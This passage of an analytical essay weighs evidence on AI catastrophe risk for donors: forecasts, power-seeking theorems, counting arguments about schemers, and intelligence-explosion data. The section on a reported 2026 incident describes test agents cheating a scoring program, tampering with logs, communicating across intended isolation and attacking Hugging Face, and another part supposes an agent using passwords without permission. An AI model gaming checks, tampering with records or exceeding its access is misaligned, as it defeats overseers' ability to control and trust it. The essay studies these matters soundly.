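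Even professional forecasters can misdescribe what an estimate measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of its members would say in 2030 that events most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average prediction was 23 per cent. The institute at first reported this as the probability of the scenario, and a critic who writes as titotal pointed out the error. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the correction. A panellist could expect 23 per cent of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario while believing that rapid progress had no chance of happening.

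### Multiplying premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to build an estimate from its parts. His 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the argument for one kind of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
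|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
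| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5 per cent, and in 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, and it is useful because critics can see where they disagree. Someone who thinks that AI has no tendency to seek power can lower the third or fourth probability and recalculate the result.

But the product is very sensitive to its inputs. Raising each of the first five numbers by ten percentage points and leaving the last alone gives 12 per cent, while lowering them by ten points gives 1.8 per cent. Few people can say whether their confidence in a claim like the fifth is 30, 40 or 50 per cent, yet differences of that size across the five numbers change the total nearly sevenfold. Raising only the two 40s to 60 gives 11.6 per cent, so Carlsmith could have doubled his estimate without dramatically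 changing his mind about any of the claims.

A sceptic can also object to what the list omits. Suppose governments would probably shut down the dangerous systems after the damage on the fourth line. Carlsmith has to account for that response in the fifth number, where it's easy to overlook. A sceptic who thinks he overlooked it, and who gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of stopping the disaster at that point, would cut the total to about 2.6 per cent. The fourth event could also make the fifth less likely by provoking this response, and anyone who estimates the two separately will miss that effect.

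Multiplying the probabilities of separate premises can also give too low an estimate when the premises tend to be true together. Suppose a forecaster thinks two pictures of AI are equally likely to be right. In the first, each of four premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, and in the second, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each premise then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying the four gives about 6 per cent. But the chance that all four are true is 66 per cent in the first picture and almost zero in the second, so the correct estimate is the average of the two, about 33 per cent.

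Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can give too low an estimate if each step is judged without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each and arrived at about 2 per cent, but Trump won. Surviving the early stages was evidence that he would survive the later ones, so the odds should have improved with each stage. Carlsmith's conditional probabilities are meant to prevent this mistake, but it is hard to imagine that three doubtful things have already happened and then judge the fourth afresh, and each extra premise is another chance to forget to do so. Long lists of premises also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith's list covers AI that seeks power on its own, but not people who use AI to make a pathogen.

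### The dispute over "greater than 10 per cent"

None of these methods produced the number that most people heard in 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows that one post in the thread had 24 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, supported Coxon and gave his own estimate of more than 10 per cent within the next decade.

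News reports soon combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly, but its summary says "this decade". The Irish Times gave the forecast's date as 2030. The risk Hubinger described, 10 per cent over ten years, is about 1 per cent a year. The same risk before the end of 2030 is about 2.4 per cent a year, so the misquotation more than doubled the annual risk.

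Several well-known researchers supported the warning. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who avoided percentages but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

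The non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent and called that absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that members of safety teams are also over-represented.

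Prospect objected that journalists had hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. An alignment researcher at Anthropic may indeed know better than almost anyone how today's models misbehave and how well the company can correct them, and that knowledge bears on Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. But it helps much less with the fifth, which depends on how governments, armies and ordinary people would respond.

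Several people giving a figure of 10 per cent do not necessarily provide independent evidence for it. Hinton was reacting to Hubinger's figure, and people who read the same forums and work in the same offices tend to settle on similar numbers. In an extreme example, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and got a median of 10 per cent. This matches the researchers' latest median, most likely because the models learned from texts that discuss such polls, in which case their answers are not 241 independent estimates.

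### Can anyone put a number on it?

Some critics reject putting a probability on AI catastrophe at all. Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, says that a percentage makes guesswork about years of future AI development look like mathematics. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on prediction, compares the superforecasters' figures with a 2023 estimate by nine expert forecasters, who gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. She concludes that predictions vary so much because "we are clueless". She also thinks the forecasts do harm, since frightened people may hand power to anyone who promises safety.

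A probability estimate can seem better supported than it is, since nobody has any observed frequencies to base it on. Some sceptics go further and argue that the starting estimate should be zero because humanity has never died out. But that record includes no years in which people shared the world with machines more capable than themselves, so it is some evidence about the risk from asteroids but very little about the risk from a technology that nobody has built yet.

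Cluelessness does not justify a low estimate either. Someone who can't tell whether the chance is 0.1 or 10 per cent has no grounds for acting as if it were 0.1 per cent. Véliz herself says that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that is a judgment about the size of the risk and needs an argument. If a forecaster gives the two values equal weight, the average is about 5 per cent, almost all of it from the higher value. Critics can fairly answer that averaging gives the most influence to whoever names the largest number. A donor who wants to limit that influence needs reasons to trust some forecasters more than others, and, as with the superforecasters, those reasons are hard to find.

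An essay in the Breakthrough Journal in November 2026 suggests looking at the routes to disaster instead. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, have long criticized environmentalists for predicting catastrophe. They discuss a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND that tried to rule out ways AI might cause extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly make enough potent greenhouse gas to do so. They ask why an AI able to take over industry to make the gas could not also make more warheads. This is a good objection, and it shows how much such an analysis depends on what one assumes the AI can do, but if it is right, RAND should have ruled out fewer routes to extinction.

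The Breakthrough Journal essay also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent risk of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. Smaller catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity add at least 14 million expected deaths. Counting them strengthens the case for preventing AI disasters, although it may favour defences against misuse over work on misaligned AI.

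A donor can use the arithmetic from the previous section to check whether the disagreement changes the decision, without settling on one probability. Suppose again that the field spends $1.8 billion a year, that one year's spending buys the whole reduction in risk, and that Jones's η is 0.01. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, an extra $1 million for the field saves about 170 lives, slightly fewer than the 200 that the health charity saves. At the 3 per cent estimated by experts in the same tournament, it saves about 1,300, so under these assumptions the better use of the money depends on which forecast the donor accepts.

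Safety beats the health charity on both estimates of extinction probability if η is ten times larger, and on neither if η is ten times smaller. The choice of estimate changes the result only if η is between roughly 0.0015 and 0.012, and nobody has measured η.

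## Whether advanced AI would seek power

Three of Carlsmith's six premises depend on the prediction that highly capable AI systems would try to gain power over people. If that prediction is wrong, most of the danger from misaligned AI goes away, and donors have much less reason to fund alignment research.

### From useful means to human disempowerment

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), sets out the argument that advanced AI would seek power. It starts with agents, meaning AI systems that have goals and choose actions to achieve them. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, such agents will find many of the same means useful. An agent whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers. It can't prove anything after someone switches it off,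 and it will prove less if someone gives it a different goal. Money, staying switched on and keeping its goal would also help an agent that is trying to cure a disease or run a shop, even if it doesn't enjoy power or dislike people.

The next step in the argument is that the agent's goals differ from those its developers intended. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, receives a score, and changes to score higher next time. Sometimes the score rewards the wrong thing. OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent for collecting points in a boat-racing game, and it kept circling to collect points instead of winning the race. An agent can also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Researchers trained another agent to gather apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it from monsters, and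 kept picking them up in places with no monsters.

The goals then lead to conflict between the agent and people. People who notice that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal will want to correct it or switch it off, so it has a reason to stop them. People also use resources that the agent could use. The agent might win because it is far more capable than any person, because it has a huge number of cooperating copies, or because armies and companies have already handed it control. A company might release such a system under pressure from competitors or because its managers do not believe the warnings. The company might also not know about the danger, if the system behaves well until its release.

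The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also examine its own goals and drop the monstrous ones. Bales and colleagues reply that many people have threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way. These cases show that great ability and terrible goals can go together, but most capable people are not tyrants, and the cases don't show how often AI would combine the two.

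### Some power or enough to take over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts a weak version of the instrumental convergence thesis, that power is useful for many goals. The argument for catastrophe needs a strong version, that many intelligent agents would pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and most find the idea unappealing.

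Slightly wrong goals are not enough for a catastrophe. An AI system that valued people drinking green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. A system would have such a reason only if it cared far too little about the harm of disempowering people, or so much about something else that it outweighed that harm.

Thorstad doubts that training errors will grow that large. The standard examples come from very simple systems. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, went on to collect keys and ignore the chests, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and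 gave sensible moral reasons.

That conversation is weak evidence because a model can describe the right action without giving anything up, whereas an agent in the middle of a hard task may have to abandon the task to act well. Thorstad himself says in an earlier paper that moral understanding and moral motivation are different. A con artist, for example, knows that fraud is wrong but commits it anyway.

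Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong version of the claim that AI would seek power, which could still be true. This matters to a donor, who has to act on a probability. Suppose a donor would put the risk of extinction at 3 per cent if the strong version were certainly true and at zero if it were false. With the field's spending at $1.8 billion and Jones's η at 0.01, as in the previous section, an extra $1 million for the field beats the health charity only if the donor gives the strong version at least a 15 per cent chance. Thorstad's paper could reasonably lower a donor's estimate from 50 per cent to 10, which would redirect the money to the health charity even though the paper doesn't refute the strong version.

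### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to show mathematically that most agents would seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

In a small example, an agent can either press a switch that turns it off for good or go through a door and choose one of three rooms to stay in forever. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four endings in 24 different orders. The switch has the highest value in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that always makes the best choice goes through the door.

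The theorem extends this to much more complicated situations. Suppose option A leads to counterparts of all the futures that option B leads to, and perhaps to others. Then, whatever values we start with, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the outcomes favour A as favour B. A switched-off agent has only one future, so in this sense most goals favour staying on.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that shuffling an agent's values ignores the developers' role in choosing them. A company that trains an agent to accept being switched off is not assigning values at random. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that can help an old woman, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most shuffles of its values favour harming her, but that doesn't make a decent agent likely to do so.

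The theorem also describes an agent that makes the best possible choices for a given set of rewards, and a trained system may be nothing like that. The reward is a score that shapes the system during training, but the system can later pursue something else, or a mixture of things, as the agent with the shields shows. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli have speculated that the result applies to advanced systems trained by reinforcement learning, but they have not proved it.

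Even for ideal agents, the theorem's conclusion is too weak to support the argument for catastrophe, because an agent can avoid being switched off without taking over the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense, but this is not part of the theorem. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds that agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity could close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

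Thorstad also objects to predicting what an agent will choose by counting endings. He replaces the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland adds ten endings to the three rooms in the example above, the best ending is in Dreamland in 77 per cent of the orders. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would then choose Dreamland, and developers would have an easy way to make agents safe. If that reasoning fails because an intelligent agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of endings is a poor guide to what the agent will choose.

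Thorstad is less convincing about an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which divides the universe into regions. They prove that an agent will strip a region it doesn't care about whenever it can gain by using the resources elsewhere, and will strip even a region it does care about if the gain is large enough. Thorstad answers that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, so that resources would flow towards them. But this assumes that designers can reliably give an agent the values they choose, which is what the two sides disagree about.

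Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea that advanced AI would seek power. He agrees that power is often a poor guide to what an agent will do. For example, one option may bring more money and another more information, and which gives the agent more power can depend on what it wants. Power is a better guide when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about its favourite one.

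This supports the people who worry about AI at the point where they most need support, since the systems they fear are the ones that could take over. It also makes the behaviour of today's weaker agents, good or bad, less informative. But seizing power rules out some outcomes, such as people governing themselves, so Tarsney's result gives no reason to expect a takeover from an agent that cares enough about that outcome. Tarsney doesn't claim to defend the whole argument, and says it is unclear whether training an unwanted tendency out of an agent will be hard.

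### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith makes a related argument about "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training so that they can pursue other goals later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that behaves well for honest reasons needs a fairly specific goal. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest systems, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

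In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) point out that the same reasoning gives a false answer about ordinary neural networks. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, so a network could get those 992 right and answer the rest in any way. Nearly all the possible sets of answers get most of the other problems wrong. Counting them would lead us to predict that the network memorises its 992 answers and fails at everything else. But networks trained on the task do solve problems they have not seen. Researchers have deliberately created networks that fit their training examples and do no better than chance on new ones, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

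Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible bad goals is not evidence of how likely training is to produce one. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming does not by itself justify such a low estimate, but they also give some reasons to think scheming is unlikely. For example, neural networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape.

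Evan Hubinger and others defended a corrected version of the argument in the comments. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, and far more settings of those numbers produce a simple rule such as addition than produce any particular jumble of answers. Someone who counts settings instead of sets of answers will therefore correctly predict that networks learn to add. But to predict schemers this way, we would need to know how many settings produce one, and nobody has worked that out.

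Another commenter pointed out an important difference between addition and scheming. A network that has only memorised its sums fails on new ones, but a competent schemer gives the right answers in every test, whatever its real goal, to avoid correction. The success of neural networks on new problems is therefore good evidence that training rarely produces memorisers, but much weaker evidence that it rarely produces schemers. The commenter accepts that this reply applies only to systems that can already plan and deceive well, and doubts that even the best language models fit that description.

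Belrose and Pope's side can point to a case in which training corrected a goal. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds fixed this. Countless strange goals would have fitted the new examples equally well, but the agent learned the intended one. The agent was far too simple to scheme, so the case is better evidence about honest mistakes than about deception.

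The counting argument, as stated in *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), applies only if we have no good reason to think that training selects for the goals we want. Both sides therefore need evidence about training. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the best-known pessimists, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, offer an analogy with natural selection instead of such evidence.

### What training on long tasks rewards

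A better argument that advanced AI would seek power starts from the fact that companies want to sell agents that can work for days without help, so they train them on long tasks. Bales and colleagues describe Carlsmith's view that goals might emerge from this training even if nobody builds them in, because a system that keeps aiming at a goal is good at complicated work. But the engineer Eric Drexler thinks companies can build very capable AI without such goals.

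Training on long tasks could reward gaining resources in the same way. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks that each need more computing time than it has. It gives up on 900 and finds extra computing time for the other 100, half of which succeed. Training strengthens what the agent did in those 50 successes, so it looks for extra computing time more often. If it got some of that time by using a password without permission, and the scoring program didn't detect this, training also makes it more likely to use passwords that way again.

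This argument doesn't depend on random goals, so the objections to shuffling and counting don't apply to it. It supports a claim about particular agents with the goals that companies actually reward. Its weakness is scale, since training may teach an agent to take what a task requires, but no training task has ever rewarded taking over a country. Developers can also check how the agent succeeded and mark it down for stealing a password. The argument holds only if agents still remove obstacles when the obstacles are people, and developers miss this or fail to correct it.

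### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In the test, ExploitGym, the agents had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack.

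*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two employees of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scoring program worked.

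On one reading, the agents did what a badly designed test pushed them to do. The newsletter EHO Musings argues that the test defined success clearly but left the agents no acceptable way to fail. OpenAI's models had never completed nearly a quarter of the tasks, and METR judged at least 30 per cent to be impossible as set. A sensible person would have reported that the task was impossible. OpenAI's account, quoted in Reece (2026), says that the agents rarely gave up and that some took bigger risks as they reasoned for longer. Security was also poor. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists among its lessons that security controls must be robust and independent of one another.

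These failures explain much of the agents' behavior, but not all of it. Poor isolation allowed the agents to get out, but it doesn't explain why they tried. The impossible tasks help explain that. But customers will also give agents impossible tasks and measure success badly, so agents must be safe under those conditions to be safe enough for ordinary work.

People who worry about power-seeking see the Hugging Face break-in as instrumental behaviour without malice. Nobody told the agents to attack the company, and there is no sign that they meant to harm it. Hundreds of them broke into its systems, apparently to get information that would help them pass a test. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* (2026) accuses OpenAI of treating the problem as mostly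 prosaic.

The incident is hard to reconcile with part of Thorstad's case. He expected capable language models to be much less prone than simple game-playing agents to exploit badly specified goals, because they understand what people want. Yet about 700 capable agents did something close to robbing a bank for a test score. At least one agent understood the situation. In an excerpt from the report reproduced in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* (2026), it called another agent's actions malicious and declined to take part. About 500 of the 1,200 agents stayed out of the attack, but they did not necessarily refuse. The ability to make the right moral judgment evidently did not stop the other 700.

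But the break-in is weak evidence about whether agents would try to disempower humanity. People who expect AI agents to grab only what a task requires could have predicted it, as could people who expect them to take over one day. The agents sought access to particular systems to improve their scores, and ruling a country would not have helped with that. The incident should raise Carlsmith's fourth probability, that some systems will seek power and do great damage, more than his fifth, that the power-seeking will grow until nearly everyone has lost control.

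The agents' cooperation is more worrying for the fifth premise. Bales and colleagues say that AI could gain power without being superhuman if large numbers of copies cooperated, and these agents cooperated even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They also targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure. Still, OpenAI contained them once it realised what was happening, and to take over, agents would have to defeat people who were actively trying to stop them.

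Even the finding about motive is uncertain. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so records of what the agents did and thought are not fully reliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR thinks such investigations should answer, including whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether an agent would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Experiments could answer some of them. If agents stop breaking rules once they can report that a task is impossible, the bad test explains most of what happened. If they still break rules when a person is blocking an achievable goal, the strong version of the thesis becomes more plausible.

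Both readings support spending on safer tests and better monitoring, but the money need not come from donors. OpenAI says that preventing future incidents will take sustained investment in alignment, control and security, and it has strong commercial reasons to pay for much of that itself. Outside investigations are a better use of donations, because METR and Redwood took no payment for theirs and a company has little reason to fund an investigator who may embarrass it.

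## Whether AI will advance and spread fast enough to cause a catastrophe

Agents that nobody could contain would have to be far more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face, and to arrive before people had learned to manage them. Some critics argue that AI will not improve itself nearly as fast as is assumed in the best-known warnings. Others argue that even very capable AI will take decades to spread through the economy.

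### The intelligence explosion and Thorstad's objections

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in the 1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. A modern version, Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, predicts that hundreds of millions of AI systems doing research could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

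In 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, writing in a personal capacity, asked governments to prepare for this possibility. According to a Greek report by InfoCom (2026), they think full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. They also say hardware limits or diminishing returns could prevent an explosion.

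Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against a strong version of the claim, that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks this kind of claim needs very strong evidence, because fast growth usually stops. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

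He gives several reasons to expect AI to slow down too. One is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their chips every two years, but only by putting far more people and money into research, whose productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. AIs doing research would face the same difficulty as human researchers, since the easy discoveries would be gone.

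Some steps are also hard to speed up. If AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Chalmers, another philosopher, defended the idea of an intelligence explosion by claiming that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was how much more Alan Turing achieved in computing than an average person. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the field's earliest days, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is weak evidence that the relationship would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

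These objections work well against infinite or even thousandfold growth but are less decisive against an explosion that stops earlier. Diminishing returns mean that steady progress needs more and more research effort, and people who expect an explosion think AI will supply that effort. Chips improved exponentially for decades even as research on them became eighteen times less productive. An explosion depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, which we can't determine from the history of drugs and chips.

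### When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

Suppose an AI model helps its developers with their research, and the next model scores 10 points higher on some test as a result. This improved model helps more with research, which adds an extra gain to the model after it, and so on. Whether this feedback causes runaway progress depends on the ratio of each gain to the one before.

| Ratio of each gain to the last | Gain in round 10 | Total after 10 rounds |
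|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 45 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 52 | 260 |
| 1.4 at first, falling by 0.1 each round | 7 | 170 |

The total never passes 50 points with a ratio of 0.8, but grows without limit with a ratio of 1.2. In the last row, the gains grow for a few rounds and then shrink as the easy improvements run out. The total still reaches 170, so a self-improvement process can make AI far more capable even if it eventually stalls.

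*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. It points out that progress can be rapid while the ratio is below 1, and that the ratio can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration. The first point weakens a common argument that predicts an explosion by extending current trends. *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* makes this argument from trends in training compute, algorithmic efficiency and improvements made after training, which together multiply effective compute by about 45 a year. But companies could sustain such trends for some time by spending more each year, even if AI contributed nothing to its own improvement.

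The length of each round also matters. If every round takes a year, AI will still have finite capabilities on any given date, even with a ratio of 1.2. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that, in models with separate rounds, capability becomes infinite on a particular date only if the gains add up without limit and the rounds shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. For example, rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on would add up to four years. Shortening rounds this way is hard while every new model needs a long training run. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and that might be fast enough to be dangerous.

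### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI has reached the point where its improvement would speed up without more people or computing power. It multiplies three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort rises, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

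They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They take the first quantity to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take the third to be about 6.5. With these values, the product exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

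Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. The engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive to meet it.

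This result is fragile because both the 9 per cent figure and the threshold are uncertain. The 9 per cent is an average, and if the whole gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, it was 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7 per cent. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than people assumed, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold should be higher.

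Two of the paper's nine authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But bottlenecks can also be non-technical. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. He estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply less than twice as strong. Careful estimates can differ this much because there is so little public data.

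### Time horizons and automated research

Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its models' performance on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than in earlier months.

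Public tests suggest much greater ability. METR's time horizon is the longest task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour coding tasks with 80 per cent reliability, twelve times the length in OpenAI's records. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it gives good reason to think that real research is harder to automate than the tests suggest.

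At the more usual standard of 50 per cent reliability, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for the same model. METR said this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Above that point, METR can hardly distinguish a model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon, because both would complete nearly all of its current tasks. METR's time-horizon chart, the best-known chart of AI progress, therefore cannot show whether progress is now accelerating.

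AI companies publish some evidence that is more direct. InfoCom reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's systems carried out 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1 per cent in March. Naam points out that Anthropic's chart shows Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of the work, but doing none of it entirely on its own.

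Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or lower, because checking Claude's work takes time.

Whether AI progress has sped up is disputed. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written after the release of Mythos, Todd thought it was too early to tell, because a single unusually large training run could explain the model's results. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes a later report in which METR examined an acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, and guessed that AI was responsible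 for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR's report relies on private data and on Anthropic's own index of capability, while Epoch's public index has been rising steadily. The report is still the best evidence against Naam's view that progress has not accelerated so far. But AI could speed up research at one company without producing gains large enough to sustain the acceleration.

### Sceptics' record on benchmarks

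Several sceptical expectations about AI's abilities have failed, including forecasts that it had little chance of winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. In 2023 critics could point out that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later OpenAI reported that AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI systems can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, they succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

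Thorstad wrote in 2024 that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in performance on chess, weather forecasting and other tasks, and that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. METR's time horizon now looks like such a measure, which is also a problem for his argument. By Epoch's rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles with every 5 points gained on Epoch's index, so a 16-point gain corresponds to a horizon about nine times as long.

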